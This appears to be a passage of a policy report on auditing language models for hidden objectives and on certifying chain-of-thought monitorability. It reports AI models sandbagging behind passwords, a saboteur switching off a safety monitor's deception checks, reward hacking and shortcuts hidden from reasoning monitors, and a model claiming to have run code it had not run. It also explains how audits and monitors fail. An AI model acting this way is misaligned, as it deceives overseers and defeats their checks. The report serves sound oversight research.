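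*Pando* (2026) suggests that examining a model's internals is useful when auditors can't rely on the model's own explanations. The study trained models to follow a known decision tree, and varied whether they explained their decisions honestly, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were honest, asking the models questions worked at least as well as any internal method. When the explanations were false or missing, some internal methods helped.

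### Two newer methods

Shenoy and colleagues plant known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attach the add-on to a model whose behaviour they don't know. With this tool, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the revised *AuditBench* reports 58% for its own best tool, so the advantage may be very small.

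They also applied the add-on to the rebuilt model with 52 behaviours. It revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 when they questioned the model without it, but the model never stated the objective behind them. An auditor could therefore accurately list many of a model's odd behaviours without knowing why it has them. The add-on also produces many false reports, particularly on models without the kinds of behaviour it was built to describe.

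Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the speed of learning as evidence. The auditor trains the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random part of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily. The measure is

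R = (behaviour score after partial training) / (behaviour score after full training).

The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, though ordinary test questions did not reveal this. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the numbers in a small add-on change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, although the team had picked models that clearly showed their behaviour.

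Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires the auditor to guess the behaviour first, so it is better suited to checking a specific claim, such as "this model does not invent test results", than a general one, such as "this model has no hidden objective".

### Blind tests that included harmless models

A fair test of auditors has to include harmless models, because an auditor who calls every model dangerous will never miss a dangerous one. Britain's AI Security Institute included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double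 negatives.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and analyse their activations. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In a second phase they had 80 more hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Both results are below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

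Training on a single correct example of a test question and its answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which fits Hubinger's view that abilities are hard to hide under training. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This may not matter much for a capability test, since the examiner mainly needs to know what the model can do, but it matters to anyone asking whether the model is deceptive.

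Anthropic's auditors did much better in January 2026, on an easier task. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to evade an audit, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had responded by switching off the monitor's checks for deception.

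The automated auditor's overall report and scores identified only one of the three models. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured this evidence. Anyone who relies on an automated audit should have a person read the worst conversations as well as the summary.

The two games differed in many ways, so their scores aren't evidence that one group of auditors was better. But the scores show that auditors' claims to be able to find hidden behaviour mean little unless they also report how well the model was hiding it.

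### What "nothing found" is worth

Suppose an auditor examines a model for a hidden objective and finds nothing. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has one. Let d be the auditor's detection rate, and f its false-alarm rate on harmless models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model still has a hidden objective is

(1 − d)p / [(1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

This example uses invented values for p (10%) and f (20%). The first detection rate below is roughly AuditBench's average on its hardest models, the second is roughly the result for its best tool, and the third is hypothetical.

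| Detection rate | Probability after "nothing found" | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9.8% | 11% |
| 58% | 5.5% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 35% |

The third auditor's clean report is useful, but the first auditor's is almost useless because it lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to 9.8%. A reader who saw only the words "nothing found" could not tell the two reports apart. Even if the third auditor did report a hidden objective, that finding would probably be false, so it should lead to further investigation rather than an immediate ban.

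A real auditor's detection rate could well be lower than AuditBench suggests. Its automated auditor could make ten guesses and was told that each model had something to find. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about a real model, nine of them wrong, would be of little help to a regulator.

Repeating the audit helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. The automated auditor with ordinary chat found one behaviour, concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts and almost never found some others. With a 35.5% detection rate, five independent audits would all fail only 11% of the time (0.645⁵ ≈ 0.11). But if the auditor always found 35.5% of behaviours and never found the rest, five audits would all fail 64.5% of the time, as often as one. Adding a different kind of method should help more than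 repeating the same one.

Nobody knows the value of p for frontier models, so a certificate should give the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates and the kinds of model used to measure them. Readers can then apply their own estimate of p.

### Using planted models to examine the examiners

A regulator could measure these rates before licensing an examiner:

1. An outside group takes copies of a developer's model, plants a different behaviour in some of them, and gives others only harmless oddities.
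2. The examiner gets all the copies without labels, and has the same time, staff and access as in a real audit.
3. The regulator publishes how many planted behaviours the examiner found and how many harmless copies it wrongly accused.

The regulator knows which copies have a planted behaviour, so it would not need a second examiner to repeat the work the way engineers did in the Gujarat trial.

The test would need a fair number of models. An examiner that found the planted behaviour in all 14 of 14 models would have shown, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least about 81% on models of that kind (0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.81). Three out of three, the result in Anthropic's sabotage game, supports a minimum rate of only about 37%. The regulator would also have to keep the planted behaviours secret and replace them regularly.

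Examiners would need more access than they usually get. The methods described above require them to search the training data, read or change the model's activations, or train copies of the model. Even AuditBench's best tool, which doesn't use the model's internals, requires sending the model raw text without the usual chat format. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that the promising methods in its game need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The Illinois act doesn't mention access to models. A certificate should state which methods the examiner could not use, because the examiner's detection rate applies only to the methods it used.

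The most serious doubt about such an examination is whether planted behaviours resemble the ones that arise by accident. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, because a short burst of extra training can leave traces that a behaviour formed gradually would not. They may also be harder to find, because researchers have trained some of these models directly to conceal them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted models can vary a lot with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they apply to natural behaviour. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. An examiner's score on planted models is therefore more useful for ruling out bad examiners than for proving that a good one would catch a real hidden objective. The regulator should plant behaviours in several ways and report the results for each separately, since an average could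 hide a complete failure on the hardest kind.

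## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it acts

Most of the methods for finding a hidden objective need tools and access that outside examiners seldom get, but reading what a model writes before it answers needs only the text. Many current models, called reasoning models, write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they reply or act. A model fixing a bug might list three possible causes, rule out two and plan a test of the third.

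Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why models write out their reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. The text is therefore part of how the model reaches its answer, whereas the bank chatbot in the IEEE example made up its explanation afterwards.

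A model's written reasoning takes little human effort to check because another language model can read it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that they had prompted GPT-4o to read a coding agent's reasoning during training and flag reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. GPT-4o did much better than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. For one shortcut, leaving the tests early so that the code appeared to pass, reading the reasoning raised the detection rate from 60% to 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). An outside examiner still needs the developer's help to see the full reasoning, because companies often show users only a summary.

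### Why the reasoning is readable, and why that may not last

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, make the case for relying on a model's written reasoning. They give two reasons why it can reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model has to write out some of its reasoning, because in the usual design (the transformer) a long chain of steps can only pass through the text. On easier tasks, it often writes out its intentions anyway, including phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

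Written reasoning is a much stronger guide to why a model acts when the model needs to write to complete the task than when it writes out of habit. Secretly sabotaging a large project probably takes long planning, so some of the plan should appear in the text. A model can give one bad answer without planning, and the next round of training could remove its habit of explaining itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to write, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. Even on a hard task, the incriminating part might be missing from what it writes.

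They also call the opportunity fragile. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model only for its results, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. That changes if the developer also rewards or penalises the reasoning. Training the final answers to look good may have a similar but weaker effect, since the same weights produce the answers and the reasoning. Much longer training could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and new designs might let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

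Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on standard tests of how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning. Developers would publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They would also consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. If late training made the reasoning less informative, for example, a developer might release an earlier saved version.

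### How often models mention a hint

In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned using it. Naru News reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time on average, and its Japanese edition gives 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it left out the hint as when it mentioned it, and it often worked through the options one by one.

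Silence therefore says little. Suppose an examiner thinks it equally likely that Claude did or did not use a hint, and that Claude never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If the reasoning is silent, the probability that Claude used the hint falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

A mention, on the other hand, would settle the matter.

Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the result doesn't show that models could leave a long, complicated plan out of their text. Korbak and colleagues criticise such tests in general for using simple questions and for not distinguishing what models must write from what they tend to write. Both models are also nearly two years old.

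### Turning monitorability into a score

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data that OpenAI uses, and scoring code. The evaluations measure whether a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. This requires less than a complete account of what the model computed, which the researchers think may be impossible to measure. For example, a model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the reasoning. A good score therefore shows that a monitor can detect certain kinds of behaviour without necessarily knowing why the model acts as it does.

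The tests come in three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- Process tests check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took, such as the chain of lemmas in a proof.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can spot a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

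*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, g-mean², as the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that catches a quarter of true cases and never raises a false alarm also scores 0.25, but its alarms are worth acting on. A certificate should give both rates, because a low score alone doesn't distinguish these two monitors.

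Chance can distort the score too. For each problem in an intervention test, OpenAI collects 30 responses with the change and 30 without. If 12 of the 30 responses with a hint give the hinted answer, against 9 of the 30 without, the gap could easily be luck, in which case the monitor would lose points for missing an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use 18 responses from each set to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and score the monitor on the remaining 12 from each set. If fewer than 10% of the problems show an effect, they don't report a result.

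The new method changed one of their findings. Monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging during a training run. But from about step 600 onwards, too few problems showed a real effect under the new method. The model had mostly been getting those answers wrong by accident, so there was little sandbagging to detect.

Other groups have run the same tests, which is a good sign for a common standard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 30 responses per set and finds that Beam matches another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the process tests. But groups follow different rules: *Monitorability as a Free Gift* includes only cases where the change alters at least 5% of a model's outputs, while OpenAI applies a statistical test to each problem. A certifier would have to choose one rule and use it consistently.

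*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a less demanding method, which uses any capable language model to rate how legible the reasoning is and how much of it is written out. This could serve as a quick check after a minor update, but it might give a high score to Claude's long, tidy reasoning that left out the hint.

### The measurements of late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but newer results are worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports, from the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, that many of the properties monitoring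 depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more without writing, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. This conclusion is more believable because it is unwelcome to OpenAI, which relies on this kind of monitoring.

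### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also damage a model's written reasoning unintentionally. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

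| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggest that it was taking more shortcuts, but someone who only searched its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that it was taking far fewer. If the number of shortcuts rose by the full 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number openly discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80, so a reader could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

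In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change. It compares one small run with only one other, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But OpenAI saw a similar pattern in 2025, when it deliberately penalised a model's reasoning. The model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned the cheating in its reasoning, as Naru News reports.

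Such accidents don't always do much harm. OpenAI also discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning by mistake, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. An examiner therefore has to measure the reasoning as well as ask how the developer trained the model.

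### A candidate criterion

A certifier could use these methods to support the limited claim that a monitor can detect specified kinds of misbehaviour at stated rates by reading the written reasoning of a named model version.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Measurement | How often a fixed monitor catches misbehaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, with and without the reasoning; how much the model can do without writing |
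| Tasks | Questions with hints; long tasks that offer a tempting shortcut; tasks too hard for the model to do without writing |
| Pass mark | In each group of tasks, the monitor catches at least 80% of cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of the others |
| Disclosure | Any training that rewarded, penalised or selected the reasoning, and the other facts listed below |

The examiner has to know what the model did without relying on its reasoning, either because the examiner planted a hint or because a shortcut is visible in the solution. The examiner should test every reasoning setting that customers can choose, since shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning shows how much the reasoning helps. If the monitor catches 90% of cases from the actions alone, adding the reasoning can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points.

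The pass mark is a starting point, because nobody knows what level is enough. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the task is easy to run again. An 80% requirement also needs a margin for chance. If a group has 200 cases of misbehaviour, the monitor should catch at least 170, or 85%, because the margin of error is 5 points either way.

Google's run shows that the criterion can detect a real change. If the monitor had caught exactly the shortcuts the reasoning mentioned, the detection rate would have passed at the start, at 88.8%, and clearly failed at the end, at 63.6%.

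The developer would disclose:

- every training run for the model in which a reward, penalty or data filter depended on the reasoning, even by accident, and how the developer searched for accidents
- any training on text from other models whose reasoning had been under that kind of pressure
- design changes that let the model do more computation before writing each word
- the monitor's results on versions saved during training.

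An examiner could check most of this against the training code and logs. OpenAI has already built a system that detects accidental grading and used it to scan earlier runs. Details that would help competitors could go to the examiner alone, as they go to the AI Office under the EU's code.

A model that fails could still be allowed on the market, but its developer would lose the right to cite clean reasoning as evidence in its risk reports and would have to support its claims another way. This avoids punishing developers for limits in the science that they can't control.

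### When a new version loses the property

A certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors, and Google's model changed a great deal within a single run. The examiner would have to repeat the tests for a new version, as with other updates to a certified model. The tests are largely automatic, and a developer can easily generate the 6,000 responses needed for a hundred problems with 60 responses each.

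Small losses are harder to notice. Suppose each of five updates lowers the detection rate by three points, taking it from 88% to 73%. With 200 cases, no single drop would be distinguishable from noise. An examiner who only compared each version with the last might therefore approve all five, but a fixed pass mark prevents this.

The tests also improve. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. A certificate should expire when an important new test appears, unless the model passes that test.

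OpenAI's voluntary reporting has worked so far, in that the company published bad news about Astra. But Guan and colleagues promise to publish these results only as long as monitoring remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, so a developer could stop publishing the score just when it became most informative.

### When developers train for the test

A pass mark gives developers a reason to make the reasoning look good, and that kind of pressure caused the damage in Google's run. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation about showing reasoning to users because public embarrassment might also push developers to clean it up.

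The criterion partly guards against this because a model's score falls if it takes a shortcut that its written reasoning doesn't mention, however innocent that reasoning looks. A developer could still train a model to mention shortcuts only on known test questions, so the examiner should keep some tasks secret and check the training data for test material. Models that can recognise a test and control their written reasoning are a more serious problem, because their scores could be too high even if the developer did nothing wrong. The examiner should trust the score less when a model's measured control over its reasoning is high.

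Some training for the score could be worthwhile. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. The method is limited because reasoning that states the answer early is informative about the output even if it never gives the real reason for the answer. A developer that uses such a method should disclose it, and the examiner should then rely more on tasks unlike those in the training.

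### When models stop reasoning in words

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but made the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, reportedly passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before it writes the next word. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of Korbak's co-authors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Pachocki said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

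A new design doesn't have to make monitoring harder. DiffusionGemma works on a whole block of text at a time, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it writes less reasoning. The paper suggests one reason may be that it still produces the blocks in order. A certifier should therefore test the reasoning rather than ban designs by name.

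Measuring what a model can do without writing out its reasoning would give some warning of when that reasoning becomes less informative. If a model can silently do work that takes a skilled person five minutes, its written reasoning could still reveal a plan for sabotage that takes a day to work out. If a later model can silently do a full day's work, clean written reasoning is much weaker evidence that it has no such plan, even if the model passes every test with hints. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants all leading developers to publish how this ability grows as their models get better at predicting text.

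Legislators would then have to decide whether to restrict a model that no longer passes. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. A compulsory pass mark would put that principle into law and in effect ban any design that failed. Such a ban seems too broad if it covers models that answer customers' billing questions. It is easier to defend for agents allowed to change their developer's training code with little human review, at least until examiners have another reliable way to detect sabotage.
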